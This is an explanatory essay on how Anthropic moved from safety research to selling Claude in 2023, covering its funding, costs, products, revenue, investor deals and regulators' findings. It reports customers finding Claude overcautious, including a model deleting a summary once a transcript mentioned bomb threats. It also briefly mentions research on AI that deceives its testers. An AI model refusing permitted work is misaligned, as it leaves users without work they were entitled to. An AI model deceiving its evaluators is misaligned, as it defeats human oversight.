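# How Anthropic went from safety lab to product company in 2023

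## Anthropic before 2023 and its reasons for selling a product

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes Claude, a family of language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise documents or write code. Seven former employees of OpenAI, now its main rival, founded Anthropic in early 2021 because they were worried about the risks of advanced AI, and for two years they ran it mostly as a research laboratory. In 2023 the company began selling Claude widely, and Amazon and Google together committed to invest up to $6 billion in it. Why did a company worried about the dangers of AI start selling it, and did that speed up the race the company had warned about?

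### The break with OpenAI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined OpenAI in 2016 and became vice president for research. He led the work on GPT-3, the 2020 language model that led to ChatGPT. According to a 2025 profile in the newsletter Big Technology, OpenAI gave him 50 to 60% of its computing power for that project, but other people decided when to release models, how to deploy them and how to present the company to outsiders. Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, told the newsletter that the group around Amodei spent half its time trying to persuade colleagues of its views. Some of those colleagues saw the talk of safety as a way to take control of OpenAI.

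Money also played a part in the split. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a Financial Times report of May 2021 in which two people familiar with the split attributed it to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Dario Amodei has usually spoken of trust and two shared beliefs. In remarks reproduced by Contrary Research, an investor's research service, he said the first was that models keep getting better as developers put more computation into them. The second was that scale alone does not give a model good values, so somebody has to work on safety as well. He left OpenAI in December 2020 with his sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president, and five others, and more OpenAI staff soon followed.

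It was not obvious that such a project should be a company. In *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation among the founders that Anthropic published some years later, one founder recalls arguing for a long time that they should set up a nonprofit and only do safety research. The same founder doubted that the world would gain from another AI laboratory. By this account, "confronting the constraints" settled the matter, and others in the conversation explain that AI had come to need a great deal of capital. These are friendly recollections in the company's own film, but the founders probably didn't invent the unflattering admission about the nonprofit, and it suggests that they felt commercial pressure from the very start.

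The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its later stock market listing, gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors must also consider the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The company later added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and hold special stock that lets them elect some of the directors. In 2024 the trust chose one director in five and was due to choose three by that November. Perrigo observed that year in *Inside Anthropic*, a Time magazine feature, that the public might have no way to sue a board that neglected safety. The structure lets directors sacrifice profit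 but gives outsiders little means of making them do so, and nothing in it discourages selling a product.

### Who paid for the first two years

Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, a $124 million Series A, on 28 May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Dario Amodei said in the announcement that the company expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term" and spoke of later deploying its systems in a way that benefits people, so products were a distant part of the plan from the beginning. Schmidt told Big Technology that he had invested in Amodei more than in any concept, and he thought he was paying for "a very interesting research lab". In March 2022, Daniela Amodei described the company to the Future of Life Institute,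 a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, as a focused research bet by a small group of people who agreed with one another.

The next round was much larger. On 29 April 2022, the company announced a Series B of $580 million (SiliconANGLE, *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding*, 2022). Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round, and two close associates, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, took part. Anthropic, then about 40 people, said it would spend the money on "large-scale experimental infrastructure" to study the safety of models that need a lot of computation. Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use quantitative methods to work out how to do the most good. Its members were among the first to take catastrophic risk from AI seriously, and several of Anthropic's other early funders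 and employees had ties to it.

FTX invested about $500 million, roughly 70% of the $704 million Anthropic had raised across the two rounds. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

The damage to Anthropic was smaller than those figures suggest. Amodei told Big Technology that he had seen enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him non-voting shares, so the bankruptcy gave no outsider a say in the company's decisions. FTX's creditors recovered money by selling the shares to other investors, which did not draw on Anthropic's cash. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reported in March 2024 that the estate was selling two-thirds of its stake for $884 million. The remaining 15 million shares sold for more than $450 million, according to Haqshanas in *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings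 Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings*. Big Technology puts FTX's original stake at 13.56%, while a social media post reproduced by Unchained puts it at 8%. Later share issues may have diluted the stake from 13.56% toward 8%, but the two figures imply 2022 valuations for Anthropic of about $3.7 billion and $6.3 billion, respectively.

The company lost its largest backer when it needed much more money. Google and Amazon took over that role in 2023.

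### Why the money could not last

The need for more came from scaling laws, which were also behind the first of Amodei's two beliefs. He had encountered them at the Chinese search company Baidu, which he joined in 2014, where his team found that speech recognition improved smoothly as they enlarged their models. Later, at OpenAI, several of Anthropic's future founders measured the same pattern in language models. When developers increase a model's size, training data and computation together, its performance improves by a predictable amount, even without a new method.

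The curve is usually a power law. The model's error in predicting the next piece of text is proportional to C^(−a), where C is the computation used to train it and a is a small positive number. If a is 0.05, ten times the computation lowers the error by about 11%, and lowering it by another 11% takes a hundred times the original amount. Each further 11% reduction therefore multiplies the training bill, and cheaper chips offset only part of the increase.

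Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, gives rough estimates of how quickly the computation used for AI models was growing. GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 mostly because it used about 250 times more computation, and the company guessed that the best models of 2023 used about 50 times more than GPT-3. It expected a further increase of around 1,000-fold over the next five years, or a roughly fourfold increase each year. From these trends, it estimated a greater than 10% chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade. It called the method imperfect and said that most of the disagreement inside the company was over how much capability each jump in computation would add.

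GPT-3 had been a project of tens of millions of dollars. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that training that year's model, Claude 3, had cost between $30 million and $300 million. He said that frontier models (those at or near the highest capability anyone has reached) would soon cost about $1 billion each, and that the trend pointed to something like $10 billion for the generation after. All the money Anthropic raised before 2023 would not have paid for one $1 billion model, and the company also had to pay for salaries and experiments. Amodei told investors that his team could build leading models for a tenth of what others spent. Even if that was true, Anthropic's costs would still grow tenfold with each generation and soon exceed what a few wealthy sympathisers could give.

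### The argument of "Core Views"

A lab could avoid these costs by studying smaller models or other companies' models. Much of "Core Views" explains why Anthropic thought it could do neither.

Anthropic starts from the claim that nobody knows how to train very powerful AI systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. It holds that researchers will learn how mainly by experiment, because a system might fail in too many ways to work out by reasoning alone. The experiments have to be on large models for several reasons. Some of the worst dangers, such as a system that successfully deceives the people testing it, may appear only when models come near to human ability. Some safety methods work only on capable models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model judges its own answers against a written list of principles and learns from those judgements, so it must be capable enough to apply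 the principles. Researchers also need to see whether today's methods keep working as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will require large models.

In a footnote, Anthropic considers whether it could study other companies' systems through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model for a usage-based fee. Research into a model's inner workings, or into how further training changes it, requires access to the model itself, so Anthropic concludes that it has to develop such systems internally.

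The essay also describes three possible cases, in which AI safety might prove easy, hard but achievable, or impossible. Anthropic says that in the last case its job would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could stop the development of dangerous systems. Frontier research is supposed to be useful in all three cases, which is much of its appeal to people who do not know which one is true.

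The point about Constitutional AI is strong, but it shows only that safety researchers need capable models, not that they need the most capable ones. No near-human systems existed in March 2023, so being at the frontier that year could only keep Anthropic in position to study them later. Some of the research described in the essay does not need frontier models at all. Anthropic planned to train deceptive tendencies into small models because small ones could do little harm, and it reported progress in decoding the internal workings of small language models. The footnote also leaves out the possibility of safety researchers working inside another developer with full access. The founders had done that and left. Their real premise seems to be that a laboratory run by other people would not put safety first, but Anthropic states this only in passing in the essay, when it calls for an institution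 that can "both work with large models and prioritize safety".

Anthropic acknowledged that research motivated by safety might hasten "the deployment of dangerous technologies", and wrote that it must make every effort to prevent this. But it also argued that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It called the choice a "balancing act" and promised to make commitments, which outsiders could check, to develop models beyond a certain capability only if they met safety standards. That promise became its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The essay gives no measure by which readers or the company could tell whether it had got the balance wrong.

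### Claude, withheld and then released

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. "Core Views" says the company decided to use it for safety research rather than release it to the public. Anthropic explained that it had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

The gap had narrowed because of what other companies released. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a rush of public interest and investment followed. *Anthropic* (Singh, 2026) places the release nineteen days after FTX's collapse. Anthropic's essay does not mention ChatGPT, but the test it applied makes most sense in light of that release. Releasing Claude in the summer of 2022 would have shown the public and every competitor something new. By March 2023, a release would show them much less, and holding Claude back had come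 to hurt Anthropic more and benefit others less.

Later accounts of why Amodei delayed Claude's release put more weight on rivals. He told Perrigo in 2024 that he had wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said, "but it's not totally clear-cut." Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reported that by February 2026 he was speaking of an "arms race" and calling the decision "very commercially expensive". Singh describes employees debating the same fear on the company's internal chat in 2022. These accounts are consistent with the 2023 version, which appears in a passage about not wanting to advance the field's capabilities. But the arms race and the commercial sacrifice became prominent only after ChatGPT had shown how much a first release could be worth, and by then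 Amodei had a reputation for restraint to protect.

### What the essay leaves out

"Core Views" appeared in the same month as the product but says little about business. Anthropic explains why it must build frontier models and says that it has begun to deploy one, but it doesn't say that sales would help pay for the next one or discuss what customers and investors might come to expect in return. It does say that techniques that make a model safer often make it more valuable too, which might encourage other developers to invest in them. "Core Views" describes competition as a general danger, because rapid progress may set off races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems. It doesn't discuss how OpenAI or Google might respond to a new competitor with a good model.

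The founders have since explained some of this in their filmed conversation, where they describe a "race to the top", Amodei's name for a strategy of competing so well that rivals copy one's safety practices. They argue that the more Anthropic succeeds in the market, the more reason others have to imitate whatever made it succeed, whereas a laboratory that declined to build the technology would prove nothing to anyone. On this view, selling a product brings influence as well as money. The strategy depends on customers paying for safety in particular. Amodei suggested that they were doing so in September 2023, when he told Fortune (2023) that many of Claude's early customers were enterprises worried about models making things up or behaving unpredictably.

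He had another reason for preferring such customers. An ordinary chatbot user may not care if a model advances from undergraduate to graduate level in biochemistry, he told Big Technology, but a pharmaceutical company would pay for the difference. Selling to businesses therefore gave Anthropic "a better incentive to develop the models as far as possible", he said, although the company had just warned of the dangers of rapid progress.

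## Products, customers and revenue: what company announcements and accounts show

Anthropic made five main releases between March and November 2023, and many of their new features suited businesses with long documents to read.

### Five releases

On 14 March, after several months of private tests with partners, Anthropic let other companies request access to Claude. *Introducing Claude* (2023) describes two versions, the stronger Claude and the faster, cheaper Claude Instant. Customers could use both in a chat window or connect their own software through the API. OpenAI announced GPT-4 the same week, as Search Engine Journal noted. The timing fits the reason Anthropic gave in "Core Views" for no longer holding Claude back.

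In May, Anthropic enlarged Claude's context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, including the question, any documents and the earlier conversation. The window grew from 9,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 100,000, or around 75,000 words, according to Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023). Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about language models, put 100,000 tokens at about 300 pages, so the old window held about 27. A company that would previously have had to split a 200-page report into eight pieces could now submit it whole and ask a question about all of it. The version of GPT-4 then available to customers took just under 8,000 tokens, The Decoder reported, although OpenAI was privately testing a version with four times that.

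Anthropic demonstrated the longer context window by changing one line of *The Great Gatsby* to make the narrator a software engineer at Anthropic, then giving Claude Instant the whole novel, about 72,000 tokens. The model found the change in 22 seconds. This was an easy test, because a software engineer stands out in a novel of the 1920s and the original was probably in the model's training data. At first, only API customers could use the longer window, and new customers had to request access.

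Claude 2 followed on 11 July. Anyone in the United States or Britain could use it free on Anthropic's website, claude.ai. Businesses paid the same as for the previous model. In Anthropic's July price list, *Model Pricing* (2023), Claude 2 cost $11.02 per million tokens sent to it and $32.68 per million tokens it wrote. Claude Instant cost $1.63 and $5.51. At those prices, having Claude 2 read *The Great Gatsby* would have cost about 79 cents, compared with about 12 cents for Claude Instant.

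Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023) compares the new model with Claude 1.3. Its score on the multiple-choice section of the US bar exam rose from 73.0% to 76.5%. On GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, it rose from 85.2% to 88.0%, and on HumanEval, a test of Python programming, from 56.0% to 71.2%. On the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school, Claude 2 scored above the 90th percentile in reading and writing and near the median in quantitative reasoning. The gains outside coding were modest, and Daniela Amodei told Fast Company Middle East that the model was "not a step function increase". The announcement includes no rival's scores, so readers can't tell from it how close Claude 2 was to GPT-4.

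Anthropic began charging individuals in September 2023 with Claude Pro, a plan that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic announces Claude Pro, a paid subscription for its generative AI chatbot* (2023) dates to the 7th. It cost $20 a month in the United States and £18 in Britain. Subscribers still used Claude 2, but they got five times as much use as the free service allowed, priority at busy times and early access to new features.

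Claude 2.1 came out on 21 November with a context window of 200,000 tokens, or more than 500 pages. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had already reached 128,000 tokens, and Willison wrote that Claude had lost "one of its key differentiators" until the new version restored it. In just over six months, Anthropic had led on this feature, fallen behind OpenAI and regained the lead. OpenAI might have lengthened its window even without competition from Anthropic.

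On the website, Anthropic reserved the full 200,000 tokens for Pro subscribers. It also introduced system prompts, standing instructions a customer writes for the model, and let a few partners try tool use, in which Claude uses other software such as a calculator or a database. A later edition of Anthropic's *Model Pricing* lists Claude 2.1 at $8 and $24 per million tokens, about a quarter less than Claude 2 had cost in July. The price of Claude Instant had fallen by more than half, to $0.80 and $2.40.

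Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) also claims that the model made half as many false statements as its predecessor. Anthropic tested it on difficult factual questions, counting wrong answers separately from admissions of uncertainty, and found Claude 2.1 much more likely to admit that it was unsure. A model can improve on such a test by admitting uncertainty more often, even if it gives no more correct answers. A law firm might well pay for that improvement, though. Anthropic also reported 30% fewer incorrect answers in tests of comprehension and summarisation that included long legal and financial documents.

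### Who bought Claude and what they did with it

Until July, most people could reach Claude only through another company's product. Quora, the question-and-answer site, offered it in Poe, an app for chatting with several models. According to Search Engine Journal, Poe's subscribers could send 1,000 messages a month to the stronger Claude model but only 300 to GPT-4 before reaching limits, which suggests that Claude cost Quora less. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Claude for drafting and summarising in an assistant that cost $10 a month. The search engine DuckDuckGo used it in a free feature that answered queries with information from Wikipedia and similar sources. Juni Learning, an online education company, used it to build a tutoring bot for subjects such as maths and critical reading.

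Two launch customers had more specialised uses for Claude. Robin AI, a London startup, had it assess parts of legal contracts and suggest wording that was better for its clients. AssemblyAI, which sells automatic transcription, later demonstrated its product alongside Claude's longer context window. It transcribed a long podcast into 58,000 words, then had Claude summarise the transcript and answer questions about it.

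Bigger and more technical customers followed. In May, Anthropic (2023) announced that Zoom, which was also investing in Anthropic, would build Claude into its products. Zoom began with its software for customer-service centres. By July, Jasper was using Claude 2 to write long marketing texts, and Sourcegraph had put it into Cody, a coding assistant that could now read much more of a customer's code. Anthropic said that month that it was working with "thousands of businesses", and in November that millions of people had used Claude, but it did not say how many of them paid.

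Selling this way suited a small company, since its customers already had users and could build the rest of the product themselves. Anthropic tried to stay below 150 employees, according to Big Technology, but gave up on that limit soon after its public website opened in July. The free chatbot had made businesses notice the model, and Clark told Big Technology that this was when the company "started to grow a lot". In 2025, Amodei said that most of Anthropic's revenue came through the API. The share was probably at least as high in 2023, because the consumer subscription was on sale for less than four months that year.

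Business customers could also leave easily. Poe's users could switch between Claude and GPT-4 within one app, and Robin AI had tried OpenAI's technology before it chose Claude. Zoom (2023) described its approach as "federated", meaning it used its own models alongside those of several suppliers. Anthropic had few consumers who used Claude out of habit, so it had to keep its models at least as good as the alternatives for each customer's task. Amodei liked that business customers created this incentive, but it also meant Anthropic could lose income if its models fell behind.

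These customers all appear in Anthropic's announcements because they were pleased with Claude. Anthropic wrote at the launch that it had chosen the featured companies and products "with care", and the announcement included no one who had tried the model and turned it down.

### Safety as a selling point

At the launch, Anthropic reported that early customers found Claude "much less likely to produce harmful outputs", but gave no measurements. The claim was well timed, because a month earlier Microsoft had limited use of its Bing chatbot after it produced unsettling replies in a long conversation with a New York Times columnist. In an interview that Rappler published, Robin AI's chief executive, Richard Robinson, said of Claude, "There was nothing scary," and called this one of the reasons his company liked Anthropic. He also said Claude was better than OpenAI's technology at dense legal language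 and less likely to give strange answers.

Anthropic credited much of this to Constitutional AI, its training method based on written principles. Developers usually paid people to compare pairs of answers and pick the less harmful one, but Anthropic used a model instead. In the first phase of training, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, then learns from the rewritten versions. In the second, it compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and further training rewards it for giving the kind of answers it picked. The Decoder explained that people write the principles but don't judge which answers are harmless.

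Anthropic published Claude's principles in May 2023. Some came from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and others from Apple's terms of service and the rules that Google's DeepMind had written for its chatbot Sparrow. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told VentureBeat that the company had found some of the rest by trial and error. Businesses could now read the rules behind the product they were buying, which was impossible when those rules existed only in the judgements of thousands of paid raters. But the list did not show how well Claude followed them. When Anthropic released Claude 2, it said the model was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses in an internal test. This was the only such figure it published that year, and it compared two of Anthropic's own models, so the idea that Claude was safer than its rivals was based mostly on what customers said.

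Those customers said little about safety in the announcements. At the launch, Juni Learning praised the quality of Claude's answers, Notion praised its writing, and DuckDuckGo praised Anthropic's help with quality and privacy. Only AssemblyAI came close to the subject, mentioning Anthropic's "commitment to AI integrity". In July, Jasper and Sourcegraph talked about reasoning, recent training data and the long context window. Anthropic would have had good reason to publish quotations about safety if safety had been winning these contracts.

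Some customers found Claude too cautious. Robinson said that the difficulty had been "getting it to loosen its restraints somewhat" for acceptable uses. In September, Willison (2023) described giving Claude a podcast transcript and seeing it delete all its work near the end, when the speakers had begun to discuss bomb threats against data centres. The cause may have been a separate filter rather than Claude's training, but the difference would have mattered little to a paying customer.

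Businesses that valued safety mostly wanted protection from offensive, strange or invented answers. Any supplier would want to offer that, even without Anthropic's example. It has little to do with the danger of a powerful system that deceives its testers. Amodei's race to the top depends on customers also rewarding precautions against that danger, and none of the customers in these announcements mentioned it.

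### What the accounts add

For years, Anthropic publicly reported its revenue only as run-rates, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*). Its October 2026 prospectus gave the first detailed look at its finances (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). In it, Anthropic reported revenue of $41 million for 2023, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the January 2024 run-rate at $87 million, more than twice as much. InterCapital, an investment firm, gives about the same figure, citing Bloomberg, CNBC and Anthropic. Run-rates also exceed reported revenue in later years.

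| Year | Revenue in the accounts | Run-rate around the year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $87 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | $1 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $9 billion |

Fast growth explains the gap between the run-rate and the revenue in the accounts. A run-rate of $87 million means that Anthropic took in about $7.25 million in January 2024. If monthly sales had risen in a straight line from zero at the start of 2023 to that level at the end, they would have averaged half that amount and totaled $43.5 million for the year, close to the $41 million in the accounts.

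For 2024, a constant percentage growth rate fits better. If the run-rate grows this way from R₀ to R₁ over a year, the year's revenue is (R₁ − R₀) / ln(R₁/R₀). Growth from $87 million to $1 billion gives about $374 million, against a reported $386 million. The run-rates therefore look accurate, but anyone who mistook one for a year's revenue would have overestimated it by a factor of two or more. Outside estimates based on run-rates would also have been too high.

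Amodei told Big Technology in 2025 that revenue had gone "from zero to $100 million in 2023", blurring the distinction between revenue and run-rate. That figure is more than double what the company earned that year and makes sense only as a rounded-up run-rate. The accounts support his larger claim that revenue had grown tenfold every year, since it grew about ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025.

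Anthropic's 2023 sales of $41 million might just have covered Amodei's lowest estimate of the cost of training Claude 3, if the company had had no staff and no other computing to pay for. They were less than 1% of the $6 billion that Amazon and Google committed that year. According to AllMind, Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, estimated that the company received 12% of businesses' spending on language models in 2023. If that is right and all of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, they spent only about $340 million on such models in total, which would not have paid for even one of the $1 billion models that Amodei expected.

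In 2023, Anthropic depended on investors to pay for its frontier models. This is consistent with the argument that it needed a product to fund its research, because new companies often sell at a loss while they wait for the market to grow, and this market did grow. But the accounts can't confirm that argument, because a laboratory that reluctantly sold Claude to pay for safety research and a startup that just wanted to be large could both have reported $41 million.

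## The leaked pitch deck and the Amazon and Google deals: what documents and filings show

Anthropic's 2023 sales of $41 million could not cover the cost of its models, and that spring it was asking investors for up to $5 billion. The news site TechCrunch revealed the fundraising in April after obtaining the slides for the company's Series C, its third large funding round.

### The deck of April 2023

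Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* quotes TechCrunch's report at length. Anthropic hoped to raise the $5 billion over two years and enter more than a dozen industries. It planned to build a frontier model, tentatively called Claude-Next, that would be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI at the time, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over the next 18 months. It estimated that training the model would take about 10^25 FLOP, or arithmetic operations, the standard measure of a training run's size.

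Anthropic also told investors that such models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy". It predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

Kowatek's *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*, a rough repost of the TechCrunch article, adds a list of uses that early testers and possible customers had in mind. An asterisk marked the uses in which a person would monitor the model. Legal documents, medical records and education were marked, but therapy and coaching were not.

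Two things have caused confusion about this deck. First, some reports took Claude 2, which Anthropic released three months later, to be Claude-Next, although Anthropic presented Claude 2 as a modest improvement and never released a model under the name Claude-Next. Second, a different set of Anthropic slides leaked in February 2026. *Anthropic's 2022 Pitch Deck Just Leaked* (Dominguez, 2026) describes ten slides that the company used before its $580 million Series B. Dominguez dates them to late 2022, but Anthropic had announced that round in April 2022, so at least one of the dates must be wrong.

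### What $1 billion would buy

The deck's figure of 10^25 operations gives a way to estimate the cost of training Claude-Next. This estimate assumes that each chip completes 1.25 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the theoretical maximum for Nvidia's A100, a common training chip at the time. At that rate, the run would take 8 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 22 million chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 chips would finish in about 93 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $44 million.

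That is less than 5% of the $1 billion. If the chips worked at half that speed and cost twice as much, the run would still cost less than $180 million.

Anthropic implied in the deck that it relied on clusters with "tens of thousands of GPUs", the chips used for training AI. At $2 an hour, $1 billion would rent about 38,000 of them continuously for 18 months, so the budget looks like the cost of running a large cluster rather than training one model. Most of the chips' time would go to experiments, failed runs, smaller models and answering customers' requests. The $1 billion would also have to cover salaries. Investors in the Series C were paying for a laboratory and a growing business, and Claude-Next was the most exciting product that might come out of it.

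### Whether the forecasts came true

TechCrunch wrongly described 10^25 FLOP as several orders of magnitude more than the biggest models of the day had needed. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that it took about 2 × 10^25, with a plausible range from 1 to 5 × 10^25. Google's Minerva, from June 2022, had used about 3 × 10^24. Anthropic itself had guessed in "Core Views" that the best models of 2023 used about 50 times as much computation as GPT-3 (about 3 × 10^23), which comes to 1.5 × 10^25. The slides may date from before GPT-4, or the comparison may have been TechCrunch's. Either way, the model Anthropic proposed would have roughly matched GPT-4 in computation.

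Anthropic doesn't publish how much compute it uses to train its models. Epoch's rough estimates put Claude 2 at less than half of the deck's figure and Claude 3 Opus, which came out in March 2024, somewhat above it. If the estimates are right, Anthropic reached its compute target in under a year. Nobody can check whether Claude 3 Opus was ten times more capable than the best AI of early 2023, because capability has no agreed unit.

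If anything, the spending forecast was too low. Within a year or so, Amodei put the cost of a single new frontier model at about $1 billion.

The prediction about an uncatchable lead looks doubtful so far, but it concerns the models that come after those of 2025 and 2026, so it is too early to call it false. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that Anthropic had just been through a rough patch in the practical quality of its models and had struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026. No company had an obvious uncatchable lead by then.

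### Who invested in 2023

| Month in 2023 | Investor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February (reported) | Google | About $300 million |
| May | Series C investors | $446 million |
| September | Amazon | $1.25 billion, rising to $4 billion |
| October | Google | $500 million, rising to $2 billion |

Google's first investment bought about 10% of the company, and in return Anthropic made Google Cloud its "preferred" cloud provider. Anthropic was seeking $300 million in its Series C at a valuation of $4.1 billion, and had lined up half the money when it made the pitch deck. Notice.co (2024), which tracks trading in private companies' shares, records that the round closed in May at $446.3 million and valued Anthropic at $4.0 billion.

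Reports differ on how much Google had invested before October. Early ones gave $300 million, but the Wall Street Journal wrote in October that Google had already invested $550 million that year. The $550 million probably includes the original $300 million, plus $250 million that Google added later, perhaps partly through the Series C. The $2 billion from October brings Google's total to $2.55 billion, the figure the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later used.

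Amazon and Google committed up to $6 billion, of which only $1.75 billion was due at once. Amazon paid its remaining $2.75 billion in March 2024. The initial $1.75 billion was more than 40 times Anthropic's 2023 revenue. Counting commitments, the company had passed its two-year fundraising target within seven months of the leak.

Amazon invested through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares later, usually when the borrower next raises money. An investor who lends $1 billion through a note that converts at $10 a share can later exchange the loan for 100 million shares, which would be worth $5 billion if the share price had risen to $50. If the company fails instead, a lender normally has a claim on what is left before shareholders do. Amazon's notes could convert only into non-voting shares, and Google's shares were also non-voting.

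### How the money returned to the investors

Anthropic promised to spend much of this money with the companies that had provided it. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which covers these deals and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, cites press reports that Anthropic committed at least $4 billion to Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion to Google's. These commitments total at least $7 billion, slightly more than the $6.55 billion the two companies had invested or promised by the end of 2023.

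FTC staff called the arrangement "circular spending". If Amazon lends Anthropic $1 billion, and Anthropic spends it all on computing that costs Amazon a hypothetical $600 million to supply, Amazon has spent only $600 million but holds a note for the full $1 billion. Amazon also gains a large customer for its data centres. One of the cloud companies wrote in an internal document that it could resell the equipment or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. Another told the press that its investment and its partner's cloud spending were separate decisions, but FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw them as linked.

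Anthropic used the deals mostly to get chips, because it needed computing power more than cash. FTC staff found that some of the discounts cloud companies gave their AI partners were much larger than those they advertised to other customers.

*Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, sets out the terms of the deal. Anthropic would use Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips to build and run future models, and the companies would collaborate on later versions of the chips. This gave Amazon a demanding user for hardware that competed with Nvidia's. Anthropic also agreed to offer its models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models from several developers, and to let Amazon use them in its own products.

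None of these terms required exclusivity. Some of Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI after Microsoft invested $1 billion in it, and Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019. Anthropic took even more money from cloud companies in 2023, but from two competitors, so it could threaten to move work from either one to the other. This probably protected Anthropic better than the investors' lack of voting rights, because a company that depends on one supplier for its chips has to listen to that supplier, even one without votes.

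### What the regulators found

The CMA decided in September 2024 that it had no power to investigate Amazon's deal. British merger law lets it act if one company gains "material influence" over another, which can fall well short of control. But either the target's British sales must exceed £70 million, or the two companies together must supply at least 25% of some product or service in Britain. Anthropic's worldwide sales were well below £70 million in 2023, and the CMA found no market in which the companies' combined share was large enough.

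The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Amazon had the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, and the CMA wrote that such rights could contribute to material influence in some circumstances. Amazon denied having material influence. In November 2024, the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) also found that the partnership did not qualify for investigation, but in this case the CMA concluded that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

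The FTC had stronger powers to collect documents. In January 2024 it ordered the five companies to hand them over, and a year later its staff published their findings without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said in an FTC press release that such partnerships could "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of key resources. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, agreed with the report only in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

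Staff found that at least one cloud company's contract required its AI partner to consult it, and that at least one AI developer could not release a model on its own before putting it on its partner's cloud. Some of the companies had considered whether the investor might eventually buy the developer outright.

Two findings bear on whether the deals sped up the race. At least one cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" that would teach it to develop frontier models and help it become a serious competitor. In another set of documents, executives at a cloud company agreed that it made little sense to pay for their own models as well as their partner's, so the investment might remove a competitor. Staff hid the companies' names to protect commercial secrets, so either finding could be about Microsoft and OpenAI.

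### The 2026 prospectus and the listing

Anthropic had to disclose much more when it sold shares to the public. Its prospectus describes Class N stock, which has no votes and belongs mainly to "strategic business partners". The shares generally gain votes only when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% at the listing, all in Class N. The founders kept 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share.

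Amazon bought $8 billion of Anthropic notes between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), so its 2023 investment was only part of the total. Some notes remained unconverted because Amazon could convert them only while its stake was no more than 12%. Full conversion would have given it 23.6% of Anthropic.

Most of Anthropic's reported losses in 2025 and the first half of 2026 reflect its investors' gains on these notes and similar contracts, rather than spending on AI. When a company's shares rise, so does the value of the notes that convert into them, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. In the earlier example, the company would report a $4 billion loss as its shares rose from $10 to $50, without paying out any cash. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4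 billion came from revaluing notes and similar contracts. Its operating loss was $693 million, Nolan reported. Revaluation also accounted for $34 billion of a $42 billion loss in 2025 (Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*).

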